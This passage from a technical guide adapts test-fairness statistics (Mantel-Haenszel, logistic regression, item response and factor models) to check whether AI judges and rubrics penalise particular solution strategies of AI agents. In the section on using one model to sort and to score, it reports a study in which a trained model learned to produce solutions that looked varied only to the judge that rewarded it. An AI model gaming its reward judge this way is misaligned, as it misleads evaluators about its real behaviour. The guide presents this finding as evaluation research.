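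To check the judge, 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees compared 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two annotators per pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. The judge matched the resulting labels 85% of the time. It differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed, but matched on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, so it was reliable only on the clear cases. The annotators also found some subjects harder than others, agreeing on 91% of algebra pairs but only 67% of pairs in geometry and in counting and probability.

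A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85% of the labels. Results from both judges supported the study's main finding that reinforcement learning reduced the number of approaches a model used, even when the training rewarded varied wording or equations. But the judges differed on individual training methods. Of the four trained models that both judges assessed, the one rewarded for varied equations used the most approaches according to GPT-5.2 and the fewest according to Claude. A conclusion that depends on small differences between groups should be checked with more than one judge.

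### Using one model to sort and to score

The two roles can interfere with each other. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge's groups as a training reward, as some methods for encouraging rare strategies do. For each problem, a judge built on Qwen3.5-35B sorted the model's correct solutions into groups, and each solution in a group of *n* earned a bonus of 1/√*n*. A solution alone in its group earned 1, and each solution in a group of four earned 0.5. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, also sorted the trained model's solutions. The table gives the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions.

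| Model being sorted | Training judge (Qwen) | Held-out judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained without a diversity bonus | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Trained with the 1/√*n* bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |

Diversity fell by 18% from its starting level according to the training judge and by 38% according to the held-out judge. Two other versions of the bonus produced the same reversal, with the training judge counting more approaches than the held-out one. The held-out judge's lower count is probably more than noise, since its counts varied little across three repeats of training without the bonus (mean 1.71, standard deviation 0.09). The researchers conclude that the model learned to produce solutions that looked different only to the judge that rewarded it. They tested this on one small model, so a larger one might behave differently.

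This experiment was about rewards, but it also gives evaluators a reason not to sort a model's solutions with the judge used to train it. A separate problem can arise even without training, when the same judge both sorts and scores the solutions. A judge that doesn't recognize an unusual method may classify the solution as a clumsy attempt at a familiar one and give it a low score.

Suppose 400 sound solutions use a common method and 100 equally sound ones use an unusual method. The judge passes 80% of the common ones. It recognizes 60 of the unusual ones and passes 48 of them, but it mislabels the other 40 as common and passes only 8. The true pass rates are 80% for the common method and 56% for the unusual one. But if the solutions are grouped by the judge's labels, the unusual method passes 80% of the time (48 of 60) and the common one about 75% (328 of 440), so the judge appears to be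 biased against the common method.

Using a different model to sort the solutions only reduces this risk, because two models can make the same mistake. Having people sort a sample is the better safeguard. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was both a coder and a tested model, but the human checks and second AI coder offer some protection.

### Comparing the actions of tool-using agents

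An evaluator can compare how agents use tools and how information moves between the calls. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops such a comparison to find out whether some models had inherited habits from others. The paper represents a trajectory as a graph in which each tool call is a point. One kind of arrow connects consecutive calls, and another shows that a call used information returned by an earlier one. An AI judge checks each possible link of the second kind, because the same date or number can appear in two calls by coincidence.

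Action-graph similarity is the average of three measures:

- **Optional tools:** the share of optional tools on which two agents make the same choice, either both using the tool or both skipping it. A tool is mandatory if every model that succeeded at the task used it, and optional if only some did.
- **Sequence:** how similar the agents are in checking data before a change, checking it afterwards and retrying after an error.
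- **Dependency:** how similar they are in reusing results, measured by the share of calls that use an earlier result, the longest chain of such calls and the share of reused results that feed several later calls.

Separating mandatory from optional tools greatly affects measured similarity. Every agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first. When the researchers counted all tools, similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by an average of 12.2 percentage points for models from other developers. But the division depends on which runs are in the sample. If every successful agent happened to look up the reservation, the method would treat that step as mandatory.

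The researchers also tested the measure by fine-tuning a small model on 200 Claude trajectories. The small model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59. An ordinary measure of graph similarity rose by about the same amount for both Claude and DeepSeek-R1, so it couldn't distinguish Claude's patterns from a general change in tool use.

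Action-graph similarity compares models, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to sort individual solutions. The sequence and dependency measures use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of an agent's habits and ignores their overall level. For example, two agents that never retry after errors would count as identical even if one checks data before and after 20% of its changes and the other does so for 90%. It is safer to sort on the underlying features, such as whether the agent ran the program before its first edit.

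Some of these features may also reflect quality. An agent that never checks its changes may just be careless. If the evaluator treats "unchecked" as a strategy, a fair metric that marks down careless work could look biased. For bug fixes, it makes sense to define the strategy by how the agent found the cause, and to have the reviewers who grade quality consider whether it checked its changes.

### When the strategy is not visible

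Sometimes the only record is which tasks a system got right, because its developer hides the reasoning or nobody saved the trajectories. Mislevy and Verhelst (1990), in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, proposed a statistical model for this situation in human testing. It relies on some tasks being easy with one strategy and hard with another. The probability of a pattern of right and wrong answers, *x*, is

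*P*(*x*) = Σₖ *π*ₖ ∫ *P*(*x* | *θ*, *k*) *g*ₖ(*θ*) d*θ*

Here *k* is a strategy, and *π*ₖ is the share of test-takers who use it. *θ* is a person's ability with that strategy, and *g*ₖ(*θ*) is the distribution of ability among the people who use it. *P*(*x* | *θ*, *k*) is the chance that someone with ability *θ* and strategy *k* produces the pattern *x*. The integral averages this chance over ability, and the sum adds the averages for all strategies, each weighted by the strategy's share.

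An earlier version, Mislevy and Verhelst (1987), illustrates the model with an invented test of three items. In each item, a person sees two drawings and decides whether the second could show the first object after a rotation. The person can rotate the object mentally or compare the drawings feature by feature. Rotation gets harder as the angle grows, while comparison gets harder with more features.

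| Item | Angle | Features to compare | Difficulty by rotation | Difficulty by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 120° | 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The chance of a right answer follows the Rasch model, a standard formula in testing:

*P*(right) = exp(*θ* − *b*) / [1 + exp(*θ* − *b*)]

where *b* is the item's difficulty under the person's strategy. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Once ability and strategy are known, the model treats the answers as independent, so the chance of a pattern is the product of the chances for its items.

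Suppose a person gets item 1 wrong and items 2 and 3 right. That would be odd for someone using rotation, because item 1 is the easiest to rotate. If ability has a standard normal distribution in both groups, the pattern's average probability is about 0.031 under rotation and 0.238 under comparison. Suppose also that three-quarters of people use rotation. The overall probability of the pattern is then

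0.75 × 0.031 + 0.25 × 0.238 ≈ 0.083

Comparison contributes about 0.060 of this, so the chance that the person used comparison is 0.060/0.083, or 72%, up from 25% before seeing the answers. If every item were equally hard under both strategies, the chance would stay at 25%.

The model assumes that each person uses one strategy throughout. Mislevy and Verhelst suggest adding a third group for people who choose the easier strategy on each item. An AI agent may well switch strategies this way, and a test would need more than three items to detect the switching.

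Even when the model estimates the groups' shares well, it may not identify which group each person belongs to. In a simulation with four items, 1,000 test-takers answered according to the Rasch model and 200 guessed. The two-group model estimated the share of guessers at 16.4%, close to the true 16.7%. But only people with no right answers were more likely than not to be guessers, with a probability of just 53%. Carrying these probabilities into the later analysis is better than assigning each person to the most likely group. A model with only one group also fit the data acceptably, so an analyst could easily miss the guessers.

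Mislevy and Verhelst's approach requires a theory of what makes each item hard under each strategy. Rost's *Rasch Models in Latent Classes*, also from 1990, removes this requirement. His mixed Rasch model assumes that a Rasch model holds within each class but estimates the item difficulties separately for every class. The estimation compares which items people with the same total score got right, so it needs no assumption about how ability is distributed.

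The disadvantage is that somebody has to interpret the classes afterwards, and they may not correspond to strategies. Rost analyzed 869 adults' answers to ten physics questions and found two classes. One did relatively well on theoretical questions, such as whether a perpetual motion machine would work, and the other on practical tasks, such as drawing a circuit for two lamps. That looks like a difference in knowledge rather than strategy. The model could not classify 18% of the people, because they had answered every question correctly or none. Fitting two or more classes to simulated data with only one real group produced classes based on random variation.

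With AI systems, a class might consist of models that had seen certain tasks in training. An evaluator should read some solutions from each class, if solutions are available, before calling that class a strategy. The classes should also come from different data than the scores being tested. The statistical model forms classes that differ in which items are hard for their members, so if those items are the rubric checks being tested, the checks will appear to work differently across classes whatever the cause.

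### Rules for the final grouping

The evaluator should fix the groups before looking at any process scores. Pilot solutions can help define them. Yang and colleagues, who studied competition problems, revised a few of their groups after reading the models' outputs, which does little harm if nobody has seen the scores. Once someone has seen the scores, merging or splitting groups can create or remove a gap, so the evaluator should put any later change in a separate, labeled analysis.

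At least two people should independently sort a sample that includes many solutions from the rare strategies, because high average agreement can hide poor agreement on these. The evaluator should report agreement for each strategy and repeat the main comparison with a second sorter.

Some solutions need more than one label, such as when an agent reads the code, forms a wrong theory and then runs a script to find the real cause. The competition study gave every output a single label based on its dominant step. In one number theory problem, two solutions found the roots modulo 17 in different ways but extended them to modulo 289 by the same method, so they count as one strategy. That is reasonable for counting strategies, but a process reward model also scores the first stage, and a single label would hide any bias in those scores. Labeling each stage separately, or keeping a "mixed" group,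 would preserve this information.

Many groups will be too small to test. The 924 outputs in the competition study average only about four for each strategy that a model used, even before removing the invalid ones. An evaluator can pool solutions across tasks by comparing each task's most common strategy with all the others, but a bias for one unusual strategy may then cancel out a bias against another. Even with 30 solutions per group, if 80% of one group and 60% of the other pass a check, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 23 points. The report should still list groups that are too small, with their sizes and pass rates, and mark them as untested so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for evidence of fair scoring.

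## Testing a metric for unequal treatment of strategies

By this stage an evaluator has a set of valid solutions, each with a quality grade and a strategy label. The test has four steps: choose how to match solutions on quality, compare the metric's scores across strategies for solutions of similar quality, estimate the size of any gap, and read the solutions that produced it.

In a hypothetical example, experts who can't see the process scores sort 260 valid bug fixes into three quality bands. The evaluator wants to know whether the check "reproduced the bug before editing" treats run-first and read-first fixes alike. "Run-first" and "read-first" describe how the agent found the cause, so a read-first agent can still pass by running the program to confirm its theory before it edits. A run-first agent fails if nothing it ran triggered the reported bug.

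| Quality band | Run-first passes | Read-first passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 15 |
| Good | 36 of 60 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 25 |
| Excellent | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 |
| All | 93 of 150 (62.0%) | 52 of 110 (47.3%) | 14.7 |

The overall gap is smaller than the gap in any single band because 45% of the read-first fixes were excellent, compared with 33% of the run-first ones. This higher quality raised the overall pass rate of the read-first fixes.

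### Choosing the matching variable

The matching variable is the measure of quality that the evaluator uses to compare answers of similar quality. Without one, a difference in quality can look like bias. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied whether AI judges favor answers from their own model family. They found that a common statistic for this had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers, so a judge from a strong family would look biased just for giving good answers high scores. When they instead compared different judges on answers from the same family, a modest preference of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points remained.

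To find biased questions, exam developers usually match test-takers on their total test score. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US exam developer, acknowledges in its *dif primer* that this can look circular, because the total score may itself be biased. An evaluator who has blind expert grades can avoid this problem by matching on those instead.

Without expert grades, the evaluator has to match on the score from the rubric's other checks, but these may also favor one strategy. ETS addresses the same problem in tests by running a preliminary analysis and removing suspicious questions from the matching score before the main analysis. This often helps, but Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, concluded from simulations that it does not always make the results more accurate.

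The grades also have to cover everything the check is supposed to measure. Suppose a check tests whether a fix handles unusual inputs, but the experts graded only how well it solved the reported case. If read-first fixes handle unusual inputs more often, they will pass more often within every grade band, and a fair check will appear to favor them. Wallin and Huang show that this can happen whenever the matching variable leaves out a relevant dimension of quality.

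Errors in the grades can have a similar effect. Suppose a fair check passes 90% of strong fixes and 40% of weak ones, and that 80% of read-first fixes are strong but only 50% of run-first ones are. Suppose also that the experts misgrade a fifth of the strong fixes and a fifth of the weak ones, whichever strategy produced them. Among the fixes graded strong, 94% of the read-first ones and 80% of the run-first ones are actually strong, so the check passes 87% and 80% of them, respectively. Among the fixes graded weak, it passes 65% and 50%. Both gaps favor the strategy that produces more strong fixes, even though the check treats the two strategies equally.

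Bands that are too wide cause the same problem, because one strategy's fixes can cluster near the top of a band and the other's near the bottom. In the 260-fix example, the read-first work was better on average, so errors like these would probably make its penalty look smaller than it is.

### Comparing strategies within each band

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the comparisons from all the bands into one odds ratio. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed its use for finding biased test questions. In band *k*, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of run-first fixes that pass and fail, *C* and *D* the same for read-first fixes, and *T* the total. The common odds ratio is

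*α* = Σₖ (*A*ₖ*D*ₖ / *T*ₖ) / Σₖ (*B*ₖ*C*ₖ / *T*ₖ)

For the acceptable band, *AD*/*T* is 12 × 17 / 60 = 3.40 and *BC*/*T* is 28 × 3 / 60 = 1.40. With the other two bands,

*α* = (3.40 + 9.36 + 6.75) / (1.40 + 3.36 + 1.75) = 19.51 / 6.51 = 3.00

Among fixes of similar quality, run-first fixes have three times the odds of passing that read-first fixes have. If a run-first fix had a 50% chance of passing, a comparable read-first fix would have a 25% chance.

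To test whether chance could explain this, the evaluator works out how many run-first fixes would pass if strategy made no difference. In the acceptable band, 15 of the 60 fixes passed and two-thirds of the fixes were run-first, so the expected number is 10. The good and excellent bands add 30 and 40, for a total of 80, while the actual number was 93. The test statistic is

χ² = (|93 − 80| − 0.5)² / *V* = 12.4

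where *V* is the sum over the bands of

(run-first fixes × read-first fixes × passes × failures) / [*T*²(*T* − 1)]

and equals 12.64 here. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.65 to 5.46. Both figures assume that the 260 fixes are independent, which is often untrue of AI data.

Mantel-Haenszel is a good first choice for a pass/fail check. It requires no model of how the pass rate rises with quality, and it works with many small bands. An evaluator can use a separate band for each combination of task and quality, although a band with only one strategy adds nothing to either sum.

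### Estimating the size of the gap

ETS converts the odds ratio to what it calls the delta scale:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(*α*)

The example gives −2.58. The minus sign means that the check is harder for the focal group, here the read-first fixes. By the usual ETS rule, a gap is large if it is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly greater than 1. The gap in the example meets both conditions, since its interval runs from −3.99 to −1.17. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines how strict such flagging rules are. These rules were designed for exam questions, so the same cutoff may not suit an AI rubric.

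A gap in percentage points is easier to interpret. According to Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, ETS uses Mantel-Haenszel to detect a gap and a second procedure, standardization, to describe it. Standardization applies the run-first pass rates to the read-first fixes:

(20 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.90) / 110 = 75 / 110 = 68.2%

Only 47.3% of read-first fixes passed, so the matched gap is 20.9 points. The raw gap was only 14.7 points because the difference in quality alone would have put read-first fixes 6.2 points ahead (68.2% against 62.0%). Weighting the bands by the run-first mix instead gives a matched gap of 20.7 points. The two results can differ much more when the gap varies widely between bands, so the evaluator should choose a weighting in advance.

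The effect on the final score depends on how many marks the check carries. If this one contributes 10 marks out of 100, it lowers the average read-first score by about 2 marks. Five such checks would lower it by about 10, while a check that favored read-first fixes would offset part of the loss. SIBTEST, another standard method, can test a group of related checks together. This is useful for a rubric with several checks about running code, where each gap may be small but all of them favor the same strategy.

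### Inspecting a flagged check

A flag identifies the check to examine but not the cause of the gap. In the example, the evaluator should compare the trajectories of the 15 excellent read-first fixes that failed, which are the most informative cases, with those of read-first fixes that passed and run-first fixes that failed. Some of the 15 agents may have reproduced the bug with an existing test, while the check only detects a new script. That would be a fault in how the check detects reproduction. Others may have worked out the failing case from the code and never run it. The harder question then is whether the check should require a run.

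The evaluator can also use action logs to find a possible explanation, then test it on the full set. Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, use logs of mouse clicks and page visits from an adult skills survey to look for sources of group differences unrelated to the skill being tested. For bug fixes, the evaluator might record whether the project already had a failing test, then compare the strategies again separately for fixes with and without one. If the gap shrinks, the existing tests are a plausible reason for it. Wallin and Huang caution that the shrinkage wouldn't prove that the tests caused the gap, and that its size doesn't measure how much of the gap they explain.

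### When the gap changes with quality

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio can miss a gap between strategies that changes direction between weak and strong fixes. Suppose each strategy produces 50 weak and 50 strong fixes. The check passes 15 weak and 35 strong run-first fixes, but 25 weak and 25 strong read-first ones. It can distinguish strong from weak run-first fixes, but does no better than chance on read-first ones. The odds ratio is still exactly 1, because the advantage for weak read-first fixes cancels the penalty on strong ones.

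Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the log-odds of passing as

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*Q* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*QG*

where *Q* is quality and *G* is 1 for a read-first fix and 0 for a run-first one. A *β*₃ of zero means uniform DIF, with *β*₂ as the constant gap in log-odds, and a nonzero *β*₃ means non-uniform DIF. In the coin-toss example, with *Q* equal to 0 for weak and 1 for strong fixes, *β*₃ is −1.69 and clearly significant (*p* = 0.004).

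With the bands numbered −1, 0 and 1, the model without its last term gives an odds ratio of 2.98 for the 260 fixes, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel estimate. Adding the term gives a *β*₃ of −0.13 with a standard error of 0.42, which is too imprecise to show whether the penalty grows, shrinks or stays the same as quality rises. The evaluator would need about 750 fixes with the same mix to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio that doubles from one band to the next.

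Logistic regression is the better choice when the grades are numerical or the evaluator suspects that the penalty falls mainly on the best work. It assumes that each step up in quality adds the same amount to the log-odds of passing. If that is wrong, the model can produce a false gap, so the evaluator should compare its predictions with the actual pass rates in each band.

A single continuous score, such as an AI judge's mark out of 100, calls for the ordinary version of the regression:

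*S* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*Q* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*QG* + error

In the earlier table of an AI judge's marks, the uniform penalty gives a *β*₂ of −10 and a *β*₃ of zero. The non-uniform penalty gives a *β*₃ of −10, because a read-first fix gains about 10 marks for each step up in quality instead of 20. The regression compares only averages, so the evaluator should also compare the spread of scores and the share of scores above any pass mark.

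The score has to be on the left of this equation. *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness* (Dorans, 2013) reviews a long tradition of asking instead whether a score predicts a later result, such as college performance, equally well for every group. A fair check can fail that test. One example is the earlier check that showed a score gap only because 80% of run-first repairs but 40% of read-first ones were sound. It treats equally good repairs equally, but a run-first repair that passes has a 90% chance of being sound, while a read-first repair that passes has only a 60% chance, because more read-first repairs are unsound to begin with.

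### Item response models and the anchor problem

If nobody has graded the solutions, an item response model can estimate their quality from the checks themselves. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a solution of quality *θ* passes check *j* is

*P*(pass) = exp(*a*ⱼ*θ* + *d*ⱼ) / [1 + exp(*a*ⱼ*θ* + *d*ⱼ)]

where *d*ⱼ reflects how easy the check is and *a*ⱼ how strongly passing depends on quality. For read-first solutions, the model adds a shift *δ*ⱼ to *d*ⱼ and *γ*ⱼ to *a*ⱼ. To test a check, the evaluator fits the model once with both shifts set to zero for that check and once with both free. Twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a χ² distribution with 2 degrees of freedom if the check is fair, so a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

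This approach suits a rubric with many checks and a large number of solutions. It is better than matching on the number of checks passed because some checks indicate quality better than others, so two solutions can pass the same number without being equally good. But the model also assumes that the checks are independent once quality is known. Checks such as "wrote a reproduction script" and "ran a reproduction script" would violate this assumption and should be combined.

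It is harder to distinguish worse work from harsher checks, which requires putting the two strategies on one scale. Evaluators usually do this with an anchor, which is one or more checks they assume to be fair. Wallin and Huang use a five-item example to show what happens when that assumption is wrong. The shifts are in log-odds, and a positive number means the item is easier for the focal group.

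| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Apparent shift with item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

Using item 5 as the anchor sets its shift to zero, which raises the focal group's estimated average quality by 0.8 and lowers every item's shift by the same amount. If the items were checks and the focal group were read-first fixes, the evaluator would conclude that those fixes were better than they are and that three fair checks were biased against them. Item 4, which actually favors the group, would appear to penalize it slightly. The evaluator couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because both versions of the model predict exactly the same pattern of passes and failures.

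Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, found the same problem in a real mathematics exam. The 729 students sat it in two groups, with 13 questions on the same topics but partly different versions. A test of all the questions together gave strong evidence of DIF, with a statistic of 265 against a critical value of 21. To find the questions responsible, Zeileis divided each question's difference in difficulty between the groups by its standard error:

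*t* = (difficulty in group 1 − difficulty in group 2) / √(sum of the squared standard errors)

With question 1 as the anchor, almost every other question appeared to differ in difficulty between the two groups. With question 10 as the anchor, only three did, including question 1. Zeileis considers the second result much more plausible because in question 10 both groups had to solve the same kind of system of three linear equations, with only the coefficients changed.

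A method that picks the anchor from the data led to much the same conclusion as question 10. These methods usually assume that most items are fair. One rule chooses the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. In the five-item example, this sets the median shift to zero and recovers the true values. But if the true shifts were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and the rule would report the two fair items as harsh and the third as fair. If every item favored one group by the same amount, the rule would report no shifts and count the whole advantage as higher quality.

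Some comparisons don't depend on the anchor. In the five-item example, the shifts for items 4 and 5 differ by 0.2 on either scale. That proves that the two items treat the groups differently relative to each other, but it doesn't show which item is biased.

In an AI rubric, the safest anchors are probably checks that concern only the finished work, such as whether the patch handles an empty list. An evaluator who can get some blind expert grades should also compare the model's quality estimates with them. When two reasonable anchors lead to different results, reporting both is better. If the strategy labels are also missing, a mixture model can estimate them, but this still requires either an anchor or another assumption about the shifts, for example that most are zero.

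### Rubrics with several subscores

Some AI judges give separate marks for, say, diagnosis, editing, verification and explanation. A factor model treats each subscore *j* as partly the result of an underlying quality *θ*:

*S*ⱼ = *τ*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*θ* + *ε*ⱼ

The intercept *τ*ⱼ is the expected mark when *θ* is zero, the loading *λ*ⱼ is the number of marks added per unit of quality, and *ε*ⱼ is everything else that affects the mark. The evaluator fits the model to both strategies, then requires more and more of the model to be the same for both.

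| Level of invariance | Same for both strategies | What the evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subscores depend on which underlying quality | Whether the rubric has the same structure, but no amounts |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly quality is related to something else, such as cost |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average quality |

Configural invariance fails if verification marks correlate with the other subscores for run-first fixes but not for read-first ones, and the total score then combines different things in the two groups. Metric invariance fails if an extra unit of quality adds 8 marks for diagnosis to a run-first fix but only 4 to a read-first one. If every read-first fix loses 10 marks for verification, whatever its quality, the loadings can still match but scalar invariance fails. In that case, the evaluator can study which factors correlate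 with better work within each strategy, but can't treat a difference in average marks between strategies as a difference in quality.

El-Hamamsy, Zapata-Cáceres and colleagues (2023), in *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)*, used this procedure to compare boys and girls on a 25-question test for children aged 7 to 11, with data from about 2,700 pupils. They first fitted a model with separate loadings, intercepts and residuals (the *ε* terms) for each gender, then set each equal across genders in turn and tested whether the fit became significantly worse. They also tested each question with three methods, including Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression. They concluded that the test was fair to both genders.

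For a rubric with four subscores and one underlying quality, the metric and scalar steps each add three constraints. At either step, a rise of more than 7.8 in the model's χ² is significant at the 5% level. If only one intercept causes a significant rise at the scalar step, the evaluator can let it differ and still compare averages through the other three, again assuming that those three are fair. A judge that took marks off every read-first subscore in proportion to that subscore's loading would pass all these tests, because the lower marks would appear in the model as lower-quality work.

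### Solving one task in two ways

A paired design makes two solutions easier to compare because the task and model stay the same. The evaluator gives one model the same task twice, asking it to find the cause by running the program the first time and by reading the code the second. One way to enforce the second instruction is to ban running project code, as Lin and colleagues did.

A design like this is especially important for testing AI judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate the quality of an answer from the judge's preference for how it is presented. Presenting the same content in two ways solves this, because any preference between the versions must come from the presentation. Changing the solution strategy changes more than the presentation, so the evaluator must still confirm that the two solutions are equally good. Pairs that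 end in the same patch, like those in the paging example, are particularly useful.

The model may also ignore the instruction. *Distributional Clarity* (2026) includes a prompt for having an AI judge check whether two correct math solutions use the same core method, ignoring differences in variable names, order of calculation and length. An evaluator could adapt this prompt to confirm that the two solutions in each pair use different methods, and have a person check a sample.

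For a pass/fail check, only pairs in which one fix passes and the other fails contribute to the gap. Suppose that in 100 pairs of equally good fixes, both fixes pass in 60 pairs and both fail in 15. The run-first fix alone passes in 20, and the read-first fix alone passes in 5, so the gap is 15 points. If the check were fair, each of these 25 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to favor either fix, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

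If an AI judge compares the two solutions directly, the right verdict for equally good ones is a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs like this to measure several biases. Adapted to strategies, its score is

*b* = *P*(prefers run-first) − *P*(prefers read-first)

A judge that picks the run-first solution in 45% of pairs, the read-first one in 20% and neither in the rest has a *b* of 0.25. The evaluator should present each pair in both orders, since Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the answers' order reversed 55.4% of their judges' verdicts.

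The main weakness of a paired design is that a model may be bad at a method it wouldn't have chosen. Its read-first attempts might be clumsy, and even a fair metric would give them lower scores. The evaluator can keep only pairs that blinded experts consider equally good, but this tends to leave the easier tasks, on which both methods work. Instructed solutions may also differ from natural ones, for instance by announcing the method at every step. A paired test therefore works best alongside a comparison of solutions in which models chose their own methods.

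### Repeated tasks and models

Ten attempts by one model at one task provide less evidence than attempts at ten different tasks. If all ten come out alike, the evaluator has learned about one case, but an ordinary test counts ten. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the average number of results in a cluster and *ρ* is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

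Suppose the 260 fixes came from 26 tasks with 10 fixes each, every task had fixes of only one strategy, and *ρ* was 0.2. The design effect would be 2.8, so the 260 fixes would provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. The odds ratio would still be 3.00, but its 95% interval would widen from 1.65–5.46 to about 1.10–8.2. Including both strategies in every task usually reduces this loss of precision, because task difficulty then affects both strategies.

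The design effect varies widely. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models editing files in the programming language R, repeated each comparison 13 times per task and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. At the upper end, 13 repeats gave little more information than one. The analysis treats the 36 tasks, rather than the individual repeats, as the sample.

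One solution is to resample the data many times, drawing whole tasks instead of individual fixes, and see how much the gap varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this. Another is to add a term for each task and each model to the logistic regression:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*Q* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*QG* + *u*(task) + *v*(model)

The model term is important because a model that favors one strategy may also differ from other models in unrelated ways. If most read-first fixes come from a single model, a check that gives lower scores for something else about that model's work, such as its terse notes, will appear to penalize read-first fixes.

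Neither method works well with few clusters, and even a large study may include only eight models. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the standard corrections make results look too precise when there are few clusters. The evaluator should also repeat the analysis leaving out one model at a time, and report if removing any one makes the gap disappear.

### Testing many checks

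If a rubric has 20 independent checks and all of them are fair, testing each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing organization ACT, found in simulations that Mantel-Haenszel produced no more false flags than expected. But if only about 5% of items are flagged, many of those flags may be false. If 3 of 100 checks are unfair and the test has an 80% chance of catching each, it will flag, on average, two or three unfair checks and about five fair ones.

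Kim, in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning*, studied three ways of adjusting for this. The simplest standard adjustment, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks, so each of 20 checks would need a *p*-value below 0.0025. Holm's adjustment is slightly less strict: it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't below its threshold.

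The reproduction check has a *p*-value of 0.0004, which would remain significant after either adjustment if the 260 fixes were independent. The design effect of 2.8 raises the *p*-value to about 0.03, which would not be significant after either adjustment. The evaluator would then have a large estimated gap but too little data to be confident about it.

Comparing many pairs of strategies also adds tests, so the evaluator should choose the comparisons before seeing the scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which tests a safety benchmark for DIF between groups of models, specified only two comparisons in advance.

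### Sample size and results that show no gap

For two pass rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a common approximation for the number of solutions needed per strategy is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about 80 solutions per strategy if the true rates are 80% and 60%, about 290 if they are 80% and 70%, and about 1,090 if they are 80% and 75%. These numbers assume independent solutions and a single test. If the data are clustered, the evaluator should multiply these sample sizes by the design effect.

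Adjusting for many tests raises the requirement further. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models that imitate survey respondents, the smallest difference that a single comparison with 100 pairs could reliably detect was 0.28 standard deviations. A Holm adjustment for 666 comparisons raised this to 0.48.

A small study can therefore miss a serious penalty. Suppose the estimated matched gap is 3 points and its 95% interval runs from −8 to 14. The result isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a 14-point penalty. The R study reports one estimated effect of 27.6 points but doesn't treat it as a finding, because the smallest effect it could reliably detect for that model was 34.9 points.

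To show that a gap is small, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses the largest acceptable gap, for example 5 points in either direction, and can claim near-equality only if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5. If both strategies truly pass 80% of the time, the evaluator needs about 1,100 independent solutions per strategy for an 80% chance of meeting this criterion. Collecting that many may be impossible for a rare strategy, in which case the data can't settle the question.

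Even a narrow interval around zero applies only to the strategies, tasks and quality measure in the study. The experts may also have the same bias as the metric. If they grade read-first fixes too low, they will match those fixes with run-first fixes that are actually worse, and a biased check can then look fair.

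## What changes when the test-takers are AI models

Exam developers built DIF methods for tests that thousands of people each take once, independently. An AI evaluation may include only 30 models, some trained from the same starting point, and each may answer the same questions many times. The formulas from the previous section still produce odds ratios and *p*-values for such data, but the results can look far more certain than they are.

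### Few models, many of them related

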